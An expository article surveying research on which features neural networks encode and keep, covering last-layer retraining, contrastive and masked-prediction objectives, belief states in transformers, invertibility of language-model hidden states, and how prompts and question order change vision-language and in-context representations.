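Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this method sometimes seemed to work even when the new readout's training data were as unbalanced as the original data. They first suspected neural collapse, in which the hidden states of all training examples in a class converge on the class average. Full neural collapse would discard irrelevant information to an extreme degree, since a waterbird on land would have the same hidden state as any other waterbird. But they found no strong evidence of it on any of the four datasets, even after training more than three times as long as usual.

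The balance of the data mattered much more. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1, both for training the network and for retraining the readout. Retraining the readout clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the network's, and it lowered worst-group accuracy when they were less balanced. Retraining leads the readout to the relevant feature only if the data include examples in which the spurious feature gives the wrong answer.

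Hill and colleagues also found that retraining only the readout at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network at that ratio, most clearly on CivilComments. Training on unbalanced data had therefore done little damage to the encoding of the relevant feature, at least in these pretrained networks. Retraining the readout may be less reliable elsewhere. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

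Unequal encoding helps to explain why a readout needs balanced data. Lampinen and colleagues froze networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature, then trained new classifiers on the networks' hidden states to predict a label that either feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly reliable, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Gradient descent changes a readout weight in proportion to the activity it multiplies, so a strongly encoded feature can reduce the error before the weights on a weaker one have grown much. This is the same effect as in the earlier calculation with colour and shape, but in the last layer.

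### Strength is a poor guide to relevance

A researcher who ranked features by encoding strength or decodability could dismiss an essential feature, such as the sum of four digits, and pick out an irrelevant one, such as the easy feature that Hermann and Lampinen's networks encoded even when it was useless.

Comparing the same feature across two networks avoids most of this problem, but the other features in each task can still affect the result. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report four features at once, adding easy features reduced the share of variance that the others explained, while adding the hardest ones increased the share that the simpler features explained. Colour could therefore explain more of the variance in one network's hidden state than in another's because the rest of the task was harder, even if it was equally relevant in both. A fair comparison also has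 to match the number and difficulty of the other outputs.

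## What general-purpose training objectives keep

A general-purpose objective, such as matching two copies of a picture or predicting the next word, doesn't specify which features a network should keep. To predict which ones it will keep, we need to work out what the objective rewards.

### Matching two copies of a picture

In contrastive learning, a program makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, for example by cropping it at random in two ways. The network turns each copy into a vector z, and training reduces

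loss = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here z⁺ is the vector of the other copy of the same image, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including z⁺. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss falls when copies of the same image have similar vectors and copies of different images have dissimilar ones.

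Suppose the images come in ten equally common colours. If the alterations leave colour unchanged, a network that encodes colour can rule out about nine tenths of the wrong candidates. If the program gives every copy a random colour, two copies of the same image share a colour only one time in ten, no more often than copies of different images, so colour can't help to find the match. Encoding it in z would do harm, because s depends only on the direction of the vectors, and any part of z that varies with colour reduces the influence of the features that do help. Removing colour from z therefore lowers the training loss, which it wouldn't do in a shape classifier once colour no longer affects the answer. In practice, programs usually shift colours only within limits, so colour remains a weak clue.

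Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, describe colour and object class as competing features. When cropping is the only alteration, networks can easily use colour to match two crops of the same picture, and they learn much less about objects. To study this competition, the researchers placed two handwritten digits on a 112-by-112-pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pictures with SimCLR, a common contrastive method, then trained a linear probe to name a small digit shown alone.

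| Width of the other digit in training | Contrastive | Supervised | Untrained |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

The small digit was a valid clue to the match whatever the size of the digit beside it, but a large digit was apparently enough to find most matches on its own. The same thing happened in Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers when colour and shape both predicted the label. Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small digit somewhat, to 39.9% when it was beside the largest digit.

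In another test, Chen and colleagues attached random bits to each image in extra channels, which the alterations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to stop the network from learning useful features of the picture itself. Each bit halves the number of images that could be the match, so ten bits leave an average of one wrong candidate in a batch of 1,024. Larger batches are an impractical remedy because every additional bit doubles the number of images needed to keep the matching equally hard.

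The loss alone doesn't determine which features a network keeps. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, for any single feature, both a network that distinguishes its values and one that suppresses it can reach the lowest possible loss. The choice of candidates also affects which features the network uses. If all the candidates have the same shape, the network can't use shape to identify the match and has to use colour or texture. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reviews evidence that the temperature affects which features a network learns, and that some alterations destroy the information needed to learn a feature. It also describes a related problem in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which sometimes gives very similar vectors to images with different content.

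### Lost, or kept in another form

A feature missing from z may still be present earlier in the network. Contrastive methods usually compute z from an earlier hidden state h using a few extra layers called a projection head. The loss applies only to z, so the head can remove information about colour, which training randomly alters, while h keeps it. Chen and colleagues note that h works much better than z for other tasks, as we would expect if the head discards features those tasks need.

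But the head probably doesn't explain the low accuracy on the small digit. Researchers normally probe h, and Chen and colleagues appear to have done so here, yet accuracy was close to that of an untrained network. The large digit also couldn't have interfered during the test, because the small digit was alone on the canvas. The network had apparently never learned to encode small digits in a form that a linear probe could use.

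*Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) describes a case in which a network kept information that a similarity search missed. The paper trained networks to produce vectors with very few non-zero entries, then searched for the images most similar to a picture of a cat in front of a laptop. The search returned only laptops, but when the picture was cropped to the cat, it returned cats. The paper suggests that the laptop's features had outcompeted the cat's. This is a single example, but it fits the earlier finding that similarity scores mainly reflect whatever the network encodes most strongly.

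### Filling in what is missing

An autoencoder compresses an image into a hidden state and reconstructs every pixel from it. Training to minimise squared error favours encoding a feature to the extent that it helps predict pixels. A 20-pixel digit covers at most 3% of the canvas and an 80-pixel digit at most 51%, so the small digit has less effect on the error. But even a perfect encoding of the large digit leaves the error on the small one unchanged, so encoding the small one too still reduces the total error. This probably explains why Chen and colleagues found that the random bits that disabled contrastive learning had little effect on a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a probability distribution.

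Masked prediction trains a network to fill in a hidden part of the input. A feature is relevant here if the visible part gives evidence about it and the hidden part depends on it. According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), networks that predict pixels or patches typically learn less abstract features than networks trained to give related views similar vectors. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an encoding of the hidden part instead of its pixels. A second encoder produces this encoding, using a moving average of the first encoder's weights. If the encoding omits the exact grain of a wooden table, the network doesn't have to predict it.

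What a JEPA learns also depends on which parts of the input are hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* that the loss only requires the network to keep enough information from the visible part to predict the target. If the hidden patches are small and scattered, the network may be able to fill them in from their neighbours without recognising any objects. Large hidden blocks make this harder, but some visible patches must still be close enough to help predict them.

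Xie and Alanwar tested this explanation in 151 training runs. On UCF101, a dataset of human action videos, networks trained with the masks of an existing video model reached about 36% accuracy. Revealing 100 patches inside the hidden blocks raised this to 48.7%, but hiding 100 more patches outside them did not help (33.7%). Hiding whole frames gave the worst results, because the network could recover a missing frame from the frames around it.

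Direct comparisons of what the objectives keep provide less evidence. *CI-JEPA* (2026) measured how far a JEPA's hidden state moved when an image changed. The average movement was 4.42 when the centre was covered, 3.48 when the background was tinted, and 2.83 when the background was blurred. The network may encode the main object more strongly than the background, or covering the centre may just change the image more. For text, *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) compared masked-word prediction with a hybrid that also predicted hidden states. The hybrid spread its hidden states more evenly, but linear probes were about equally accurate on both. Training lasted only three passes through a modest collection of text, so larger differences could appear at scale.

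### Predicting the next word, and the one after

A detail that doesn't help a language model predict the next word may help it predict a later one, and it is hard to know in advance which details it can drop.

This happens even in a very simple process. Suppose a machine repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 01, the observer knows that the next digit is the random one. After seeing 10, the observer can't tell which of the two digits was random. If it was the 0, the next digit is 0, and if it was the 1, the next digit is 1. These cases are equally likely, so the chance of a 1 is one half after either history.

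But the observer should not treat the histories 01 and 10 alike. Suppose the next digit is 0 in both cases. After 010, the cycle begins again and the following digit must be 0, while after 100 it must be 1. A recurrent network that gave 01 and 10 the same hidden state could not tell these cases apart later.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call what the observer knows a belief state. It is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state the machine might be in. If η is the current list, written as a row, the list after seeing a token x is

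η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine outputs x and moves from one hidden state to another. The 1 in the denominator is a column of ones, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. With the states in the order "about to output 0", "about to output 1" and "about to output a random digit", the outputs 01 lead to the belief (0, 0, 1) and the outputs 10 lead to (½, ½, 0).

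Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it's less obvious that it has to encode the belief state at each position. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial processes and used linear regression to look for the belief states in the residual stream. The first process has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal. The regression found this fractal in the last layer. It became clearer during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input.

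The second process outputs two random digits followed by their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token. The regression could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the last, but it succeeded using all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). This comparison somewhat favours the true beliefs, because the regression was trained to predict them. But the regression could not have separated beliefs with identical odds if the network had encoded only next-token odds.

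We expect these distinctions to fade in the last layer, since it only has to produce the next token. Later positions can still read the information from earlier layers through attention. However, Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use the encoded beliefs to make predictions. Their processes had at most five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens. The researchers expect that an exact belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress it.

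How a language model encodes a relevant feature can also change during training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, a language model with public copies from many stages of training. The model's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50% to more than 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. They compared the stages using a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that extracts one shared set of latents from several copies of the model.

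They then estimated how much switching off each latent would harm agreement at three stages of training. One latent responds to the word ending "-ists", as in "elitists". Of its total effect across the three stages, 45% came at 1 billion tokens, 41% at 4 billion and 14% at 286 billion. For a latent that responds to plural nouns for people, the shares were 2%, 68% and 30%. The subject's number was relevant throughout, but the model came to rely less on word fragments and more on general grammatical patterns. These shares measure how much the model uses a latent for agreement, so the "-ists" latent may still be active late in training despite its smaller effect.

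### A different state for every text

A language model could keep all of a text if so much of it might matter later. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under certain assumptions, different texts almost always lead to different hidden states at the last position. A function with this property is called injective, and its input can in principle be recovered from its output.

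In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the hidden states of two different texts as a function of the model's weights. The components of most language models are smooth enough that this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only for an extremely thin set of them, like a line on a plane. It can't be zero for all weights, because the researchers can construct weights that separate the two texts. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both texts the same state, and a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps does not change this. The proof assumes a limited text length and exact arithmetic.

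Nikolaou and colleagues checked about 5 billion pairs of texts in several language models and found no pair that produced the same hidden state. They also recovered 20-token texts perfectly from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. Their method tries candidate tokens one position at a time until one produces the observed state. It requires access to the model and the hidden states at every position, not just the last.

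Injectivity tells us very little about how strongly a model encodes a feature. Suppose a hidden state is the single number

h = x₁ + 0.001x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each equals +1 or −1 equally often. The four possible inputs give four different values of h, so the function is injective. But x₂ explains only about a millionth of the variance. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, even someone who knows x₁ can guess x₂ correctly only 54% of the time.

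A state, like the output of the retina, can contain a feature in a form that a linear probe can't read. Injectivity holds even for random weights, so it isn't evidence that training made a model keep relevant features. It only means that when a probe fails, complete loss of information is unlikely to be the reason.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, examined how well separated the states are in practice. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, no two of the sampled texts had the same state at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. The hardest pairs to distinguish also became harder to separate as texts grew longer. In a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch, separation showed no consistent trend during training, so next-word prediction did not seem to reward it.

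Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much of the input text can be recovered from a language model's last-layer state at the last position. He froze transformers and masked mixers, an alternative architecture, and for each model trained a second network, usually of the same size, to reconstruct all 512 input tokens from this one vector.

| Training of the frozen model | Tokens recovered, transformer | Tokens recovered, masked mixer |
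|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Next-word prediction | 5.01% | 5.48% |
| Reconstructing the text | 33.5% | 76.96% |

The text was hardly any easier to recover from a model trained on next-word prediction than from one with random weights, and larger models did little better. From a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the second network recovered 34.8% of the tokens in a 16-token text but only 5.3% in a 512-token text. This is consistent with the injectivity proof, because Badger measured what a network could learn to recover with a limited amount of training, and the proof allows recovery to be arbitrarily difficult. His result also applies to only one vector, while a transformer that continues the text can use the states at all the earlier positions.

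Badger also built models in which a decoder received compressed vectors in place of parts of the text. After next-word training alone, such a model copied 43.65% of tokens correctly, about as many as it could predict without copying. Adding copying to the objective raised this to 86.1%, while next-word accuracy fell only from 43.15% to 42.07%. The vectors could hold much more of the text than next-word training alone had led the model to store in them.

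### The usual colour of a grey banana

Training can also lead a network to encode a property that isn't visible in the current input, such as the yellow of a banana in a black-and-white photograph. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders and VLMs*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tested whether vision networks encode an object's usual colour when the picture doesn't show it. They converted pictures of 708 kinds of object, each with one of ten usual colours, to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They tested linear probes on kinds of object absent from the probes' training set, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

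The probes identified the usual colour with 40.2% to 43.8% accuracy in five networks, compared with 14.0% for always guessing the most common colour. Two of the networks had learned to match images with captions, and another had learned to reconstruct masked patches. The small differences between the networks suggest that the training objective mattered little for this feature. Larger versions of one network, DINOv2, encoded usual colour better, with accuracy rising from 41.8% to 48.0%.

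As a check, the researchers also converted pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, to greyscale. Probes could no longer recover the unusual colour, but they could still recover the object's usual colour. The study did not compare the networks with untrained ones, so some of the accuracy may come from shapes and textures that go with certain colours and that even random weights preserve.

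The researchers then examined how this information changed when the vision network was trained further as part of a vision-language model. They probed the vision network before and after this training, and also probed the image positions inside the language model. The table gives the best accuracy at each stage.

| Model and feature | Vision network before | Vision network after | Inside the language model |
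|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Molmo, usual colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| Molmo, object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl, usual colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| PaliGemma, usual colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| PaliGemma, object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, further training made both features harder to decode from the vision network, but they became easier to decode again later in the model. The language model receives the picture only through the vision network, so the vision network must have kept the information about the object in a form that the probe missed, perhaps because the probe was linear or read an average over all the patches. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery for objects occurred in the component that connects the vision network to the language model. The recovery of usual colour is harder to interpret,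 because a language model that recognises a banana might supply "yellow" from its own weights.

A model can encode an object's usual colour without being able to report it. When asked for the usual colour of the object in a grey picture, Molmo was right for 44.5% of objects and mPLUG-Owl for 25.6%. PaliGemma was right for only 4.1%, although a probe could decode the colour from its language model with 43.2% accuracy. When asked for the colour visible in the picture, which was always grey, none of the three models was right for more than 23.4% of objects.

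## How a question or instruction changes what is encoded

A prompt can make a feature relevant or ignored without changing the model's weights. It may also change how the model encodes a picture, depending first on where the question appears in the input.

### What an image position can read

Image positions receive information only from what comes before them, so a question can change their hidden states only if it precedes the image. A question that follows the image affects only its own positions and later ones, which retrieve the relevant information from the image.

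*Ask Twice, Look Twice* measures the difference in Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing each image patch's hidden state with its state when the model receives the image alone. When the question comes after the image, the average cosine similarity is 0.91, which is below 1 only because a general system message precedes the image in every prompt. When the question comes before the image, the average falls to 0.86, and some patches fall as low as 0.62. The question therefore shifts the average less than the system message does, but it changes some patches a lot.

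Text that changes a model's hidden states may not make them more useful. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested whether text before an image improves the image values in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. These values are the vectors that attention heads read from the image positions. They used the values, rather than the model's answers, to pick out the object that a phrase describes, match points between two pictures, and divide street scenes into regions. Each task has its own score out of 100.

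| Text before the image | Object from a phrase | Matching points | Night-time motorway scenes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64.8 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| Relevant | 65.3 | 46.5 | 68.2 |
| Random sentence | 64.4 | 45.8 | 63.2 |
| Wrong description | not tested | 44.9 | 62.1 |

The relevant text was a caption in the first task, the object's name in the second, and a statement of the time of day and road type in the third. Only the third made a large difference. These texts also describe the picture, so the image positions may have improved by copying information from the text. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model encodes a visible feature more strongly because the prompt makes it relevant.

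### Marking the object in question

Song and colleagues avoided this problem with prompts that make a feature relevant without stating its value. For example, "Focus on the color of each object in the image" doesn't mention a specific colour, so a stronger encoding of red can't come from the word "red". They tested Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, and put the text before the image. Most of their scenes contained two or three objects, each with one of six colours and one of six shapes, and no two objects in a scene shared a colour or shape. Every object filled a block of four by four image patches, so they knew exactly which hidden states corresponded to it.

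Song and colleagues first looked for a sign that the model had identified the object a question was about. The questions asked how many objects had a certain colour or shape, whether any object did, or what was to the left of, to the right of, above or below a certain object. For each of these three kinds of question, they trained linear probes on 1,000 images to tell from an object's hidden states whether the question was about that object.

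A red heart looks the same whether the question is about red objects or blue ones, so a probe can succeed only if the text has changed the heart's hidden states. In Qwen, the probes were near chance (50%) in the early layers and most accurate in the middle to late layers. They stayed at chance in every layer with three control prompts: an empty one, a caption that listed every object in the scene, and a caption that listed three absent objects. So just mentioning an object was not enough to mark it as relevant.

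To test whether the model uses this marker, the researchers gave it the same image with two questions that differed only in which object they asked about. They took an object's hidden states when the question was about it, subtracted its hidden states when the question was about the other object, and averaged the differences over many images. If the model does use the marker, adding this average to another object's hidden states should make the model treat that object as relevant too. For example, when Qwen has correctly counted one green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross should change its answer to two.

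Before the intervention, Qwen answered 94% of the counting questions, 89% of the yes-or-no questions and 99% of the spatial questions correctly. The intervention changed about 60% of the correct answers to counting questions and nearly all of the correct answers to the other two kinds. Vectors from one kind of question usually worked on the others, although the spatial vector did not work well on counting questions. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on 100 photographs of ordinary objects, so the marker is not tied to particular shapes or colours.

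Random vectors of the same length worked less well, but large ones could turn a "yes" into a "no" by damaging the object's encoding. Song and colleagues ruled out such damage by limiting all their vectors to strengths at which random ones still failed. However, they also added the vectors across a block of 15 layers, which no ordinary question does. In Che and Li's terms, the results show that the marker can control the answer. They are weaker evidence about how much the model relies on the marker's natural value.

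### Amplifying the attribute in question

A prompt can also change how strongly the model encodes an object's colour or shape. Song and colleagues calculated a direction for each of the six colours and six shapes from images without text. For red, they averaged the hidden states of all red objects and subtracted the average for all objects. They then projected an object's hidden states onto the direction for its own colour or shape and compared the results across prompts.

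The baseline for the shape and colour instructions was a caption that named every object's colour and shape. Compared with this caption, each instruction strengthened the encoding of its own attribute and only slightly strengthened that of the other. This is a demanding comparison because the caption already named each shape. The shape instruction named none, yet it strengthened the encoding of shape more than the caption did.

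Song and colleagues also found that a red square's projection onto "square" was higher under the shape instruction than under the colour instruction, while its projection onto "red" was lower. Its projection onto shapes absent from the image, such as "circle", was also slightly lower. They take this as a sign that the model actively suppresses whatever the prompt does not select.

However, amplification alone could produce both falls. The projection onto "red" may be lower under the shape instruction only because the colour instruction raised it. The fall for the absent shapes could follow from how the six shape directions were computed, each by subtracting the same overall average. If the shapes are equally common and their directions were equally long before scaling, the six directions add up to zero, so a rise along one means that the other five fall by a fifth as much on average. The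 comparison with the caption is more informative, and it shows no weakening of the ignored attribute.

The size of the amplification is hard to judge because Song and colleagues plot it as a difference between projections, in the units of the hidden state, instead of as a share of the original projection. Their similarity analysis gives a rough idea. They showed Qwen single objects, one for each of the 36 combinations of colour and shape, and asked for either the shape or the colour. They then correlated the similarities between the objects' hidden states with an ideal pattern for each attribute. The shape pattern fitted better under both questions, although asking about colour instead of shape improved the fit of the colour pattern and worsened that of the shape pattern. Shape's larger influence wasn't a result of frequency, because both attributes had six equally common values.

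Asking about an object can also strengthen the encoding of its attributes. In one test, two objects overlapped, and the prompt asked for a description of the one in front or the one behind. Each prompt increased the projections onto the colour and shape of the object it asked about, while projections onto absent colours and shapes hardly changed. Questions about the object to the left or right of a landmark had a similar effect. The amplification appeared in late layers, several layers after a probe could first decode which object the prompt asked about. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then strengthens its attributes.

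To test whether this strengthening matters for the answer, they froze the hidden states of the object in question from a chosen layer onwards, so that later layers could not change them. They measured confidence as the logit of that object's colour minus the logit of the other object's colour, and did the same for shape. Freezing reduced this difference whichever layer it started from, including the last few, where the strengthening was greatest.

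But freezing blocks every change that later layers make to the object's states, not just the amplification. In a more specific intervention, the researchers added or subtracted the direction for a colour or shape at one object's position. Doing this at the object in question changed the model's confidence much more than doing it at the other object. Together, the two tests make it likely that the amplified encoding contributes to the answer. Both measured confidence, so they don't show how many answers would be wrong without the amplification.

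Song and colleagues repeated the marker, steering and amplification tests on InternVL3 and found the same general pattern. For this model, they had to leave out negated questions such as "How many not circle shapes?" when calculating the marker for counting and yes-or-no questions, because the negated questions gave poor results.

### Why asking first can lower accuracy

Most models answer less accurately when the question comes before the image, although this order should help if it strengthens the relevant features. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, compared the two orders in three models on three collections of questions. In every case, accuracy was 6 to 26 percentage points lower with the question first.

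*Ask Twice, Look Twice* found the same problem in four of five models and also tried other arrangements. These are its results for Qwen3-VL-8B. NaturalBench and Winoground use closely matched pictures and texts, and a group of items counts as correct only if the model gets all of them right. VQAv2 has ordinary questions with free-form answers.

| Order of the prompt | NaturalBench | Winoground | VQAv2 |
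|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question, image | 27.0% | 22.3% | 81.1% |
| Image, question | 35.1% | 31.8% | 83.4% |
| Question, image, question | 35.0% | 37.5% | 82.1% |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4% | 40.3% | 83.8% |

The model's errors with the question first seem to arise because the last position, where it produces its answer, attends little to a question hundreds of image tokens earlier. In 150 pairs that the model answered correctly only with the question last, the answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.148 with the question last and 0.068 with the question first. The model also settled early on a wrong answer in 41% of these pairs with the question first, compared with 2% with the question last. The image states are probably not the cause, because with the question first, patches moved towards concepts in the question and regions of the picture still decoded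 to the right objects.

Because the researchers picked these pairs for their outcomes, they also ran a causal test on 250 pairs chosen without regard to the answers. They blocked the answer position from attending directly to either the question or the image. When the question came last, blocking the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and blocking the image had no effect. When the question came first, blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points and blocking the question made almost no difference.

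The order of the question and the image affects where a model can select relevant details. If the question comes first, the model can adjust how it encodes the image. If the question comes last, the image states don't change with the question, and the model selects from them as it processes the question. It can then answer even when the answer position can't attend to the image, because the question positions have already taken in information from the image and the answer position can get the relevant details from them.

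Putting the question both before and after the image allows both kinds of selection. The image states are the same as with the question first, and the answer position again has a question nearby. For Qwen3-VL-8B, this recovered the lost accuracy on NaturalBench and exceeded the question-last result by 5.7 points on Winoground, but fell slightly below it on VQAv2. Any benefit from adjusting the image states therefore depends on the task. The Winoground gain could also come from repeating the question. A prompt with both copies after the image would separate these explanations, because it repeats the question without changing the image states.

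Distance alone may not explain why the question-first order fails. Developers usually train these models with the image first, so question-first prompts are less common in training. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that repeating the image helped more when each copy came before its question than when it came after. Gemma-3-27B, the one model without a gap, was also the largest and the only one whose image positions could read later patches of the same image, so its result doesn't identify the cause either. Gupta and Gandelsman narrowed down where the failure occurs by replacing hidden states from the question-first prompt with those from the image-first prompt. The replacement had almost no effect in early layers but restored accuracy in a narrow band of middle layers.

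### Instructions and examples in text

A text prompt can specify a task with an instruction or with solved examples. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared how the two methods affect a sentence's hidden states. The sentences were artificial and had independent labels for sentiment, topic and intent, so a prompt could make one of these features relevant and the other two irrelevant.

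They measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories of each feature relative to the number of dimensions the hidden states occupied. At the sentence positions, examples made the sentiment categories easier to separate in the early and middle layers, but an instruction changed little. At the last position, an instruction improved separation from about the eighth layer on, and examples improved it further. Surprisingly, examples with wrong labels had nearly the same effect at the sentence positions as examples with right ones. The model seems to have adjusted its encoding to the kind of sentence it was given more than to the link between sentences and labels.

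The weak effect of instructions on how the sentence is encoded contrasts with Song and colleagues' results for images. This may be partly because Kirsanov and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They also measured how separable whole categories were, while Song and colleagues measured shifts along directions for particular attributes. A small shift of that kind might not change separability much.

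Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, argue that examples in a prompt work mainly by removing information about other tasks from the hidden state at the last position. Without examples, a prompt such as "Donald Trump, label:" doesn't specify whether the model should output a profession, a gender or something else, and they argue that the hidden state then contains information for several possible tasks at once. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on nine tasks, six of which were classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews.

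They first tried to produce the effect without examples. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state h at the last position with

h′ = h W₁W₂

The first matrix, W₁, compresses the state into a few numbers, and W₂ expands these back to the original size. Cho and colleagues trained only these two matrices, using 2,048 labelled inputs, and in later layers they blocked the last position from reading earlier ones. Without the filter, Llama 3.2-1B produced the right label for only 4.49% of inputs in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, mainly because it could output any word. Filters that kept 0.7% of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level, and even those with two dimensions helped considerably.

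This shows that the hidden state already contained the sentiment. It is less clear that the filter brought it out by removing other information, because the filter can also rotate and amplify what it keeps. In another test, Cho and colleagues took a filter trained to produce "positive" and "negative" and retrained it to produce "A" and "B". Accuracy reached 88% when they retrained both matrices and 84% when they retrained only W₂, but stayed at zero when they retrained only W₁. W₂ therefore converts the sentiment into a form that produces particular words. A stricter test of removal would use a projection that removes part of the state and leaves the rest unchanged.

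Cho and colleagues then looked for the same effect in ordinary prompts with examples. They measured the share of the hidden states' variance along its main direction, and the ratio of the variance after applying the filter to the variance before. As they added examples, the ratio rose in the later layers and closely followed accuracy. The share along the main direction reached about 60%, although on SST-2 it fell before it rose. Instructions can evidently improve answers without concentrating the hidden states in this way. They hardly affected either measure, but for Llama 3.2-1B on SST-2, a basic instruction raised accuracy from 4.49% to 22.27%, and naming the possible labels raised it to 48.83%, compared with 87.40% for eight examples.

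To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers switched off one head at a time and selected those whose removal lowered the second measure most, which they call denoising heads. These are mostly different from induction heads, which find an earlier passage similar to the current one and copy what followed it. An induction head can copy a label from the examples, but this doesn't help when the correct label isn't among them. The table shows accuracy in that case, with eight examples in the prompt.

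| Model | All heads on | Denoising heads off | Same number of random heads off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 14.54% | 1.06% | 10.65% |
| Llama 3-8B | 21.66% | 7.52% | 18.94% |
| Llama 3-13B Instruct (SST-2 only) | 29.59% | 10.35% | 32.13% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 23.49% | 11.59% | 26.82% |
| Qwen 2.5-3B Instruct | 48.70% | 37.51% | 46.32% |

With randomly chosen examples, which often included the correct label, switching off the denoising heads lowered accuracy from 71.02% to 55.04% in Llama 3.2-1B and by only 1.7 to 5.6 points in the other models. The heads affect accuracy, especially when the model can't copy the correct label from the examples. But they may do more than concentrate the hidden states, so these drops are only indirect evidence that the concentration improves accuracy.

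The removal account also has limits, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge. No filter improved on the unfiltered model at naming a country's capital. They explain that each capital belongs to one country, so the answer still identifies the input and the model has nothing to discard. Filters helped when the task was to name a person's profession, which many people share.

### Amplification or removal

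Both of the measures that Cho and colleagues use are shares, and a feature's share can rise because the feature grows or because everything else shrinks. Suppose a hidden state encodes a relevant feature with a variance of 1 and an ignored one with a variance of 9, in separate directions. The relevant feature's share is 10%. The model could raise it to 50% by amplifying the relevant feature or by weakening the ignored one. If each direction also has noise with a variance of 1, the best linear probe recovers these shares of each feature's variance (R²):

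| Change | Relevant feature's share | R² for relevant feature | R² for ignored feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Relevant feature amplified | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ignored feature weakened | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the last case removes information. The denoising heads may be closer to the second case. In examples Cho and colleagues examined, one such head attended mainly to sentiment words in the sentence the model had to classify. They describe this as amplifying the relevant information and so reducing the rest relative to it.

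Whether a model amplifies the relevant feature or weakens the ignored one may matter less for later layers. Llama and Qwen models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward block, so if there is little noise, the two changes are indistinguishable after rescaling. Amplification can therefore reduce an ignored feature's influence without making that feature harder for a probe to decode.

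What is encoded also depends on the token position. Song and colleagues measured amplification at the image positions, while Cho and colleagues measured concentration at the last position, which only has to produce the next word. A model can focus on sentiment at the last position and keep the topic at the positions of the sentence, where it remains available to later tokens. Kirsanov and colleagues report that examples of one task can make the categories of an unrelated task easier to separate, which would be hard to explain if examples removed everything irrelevant throughout the model.

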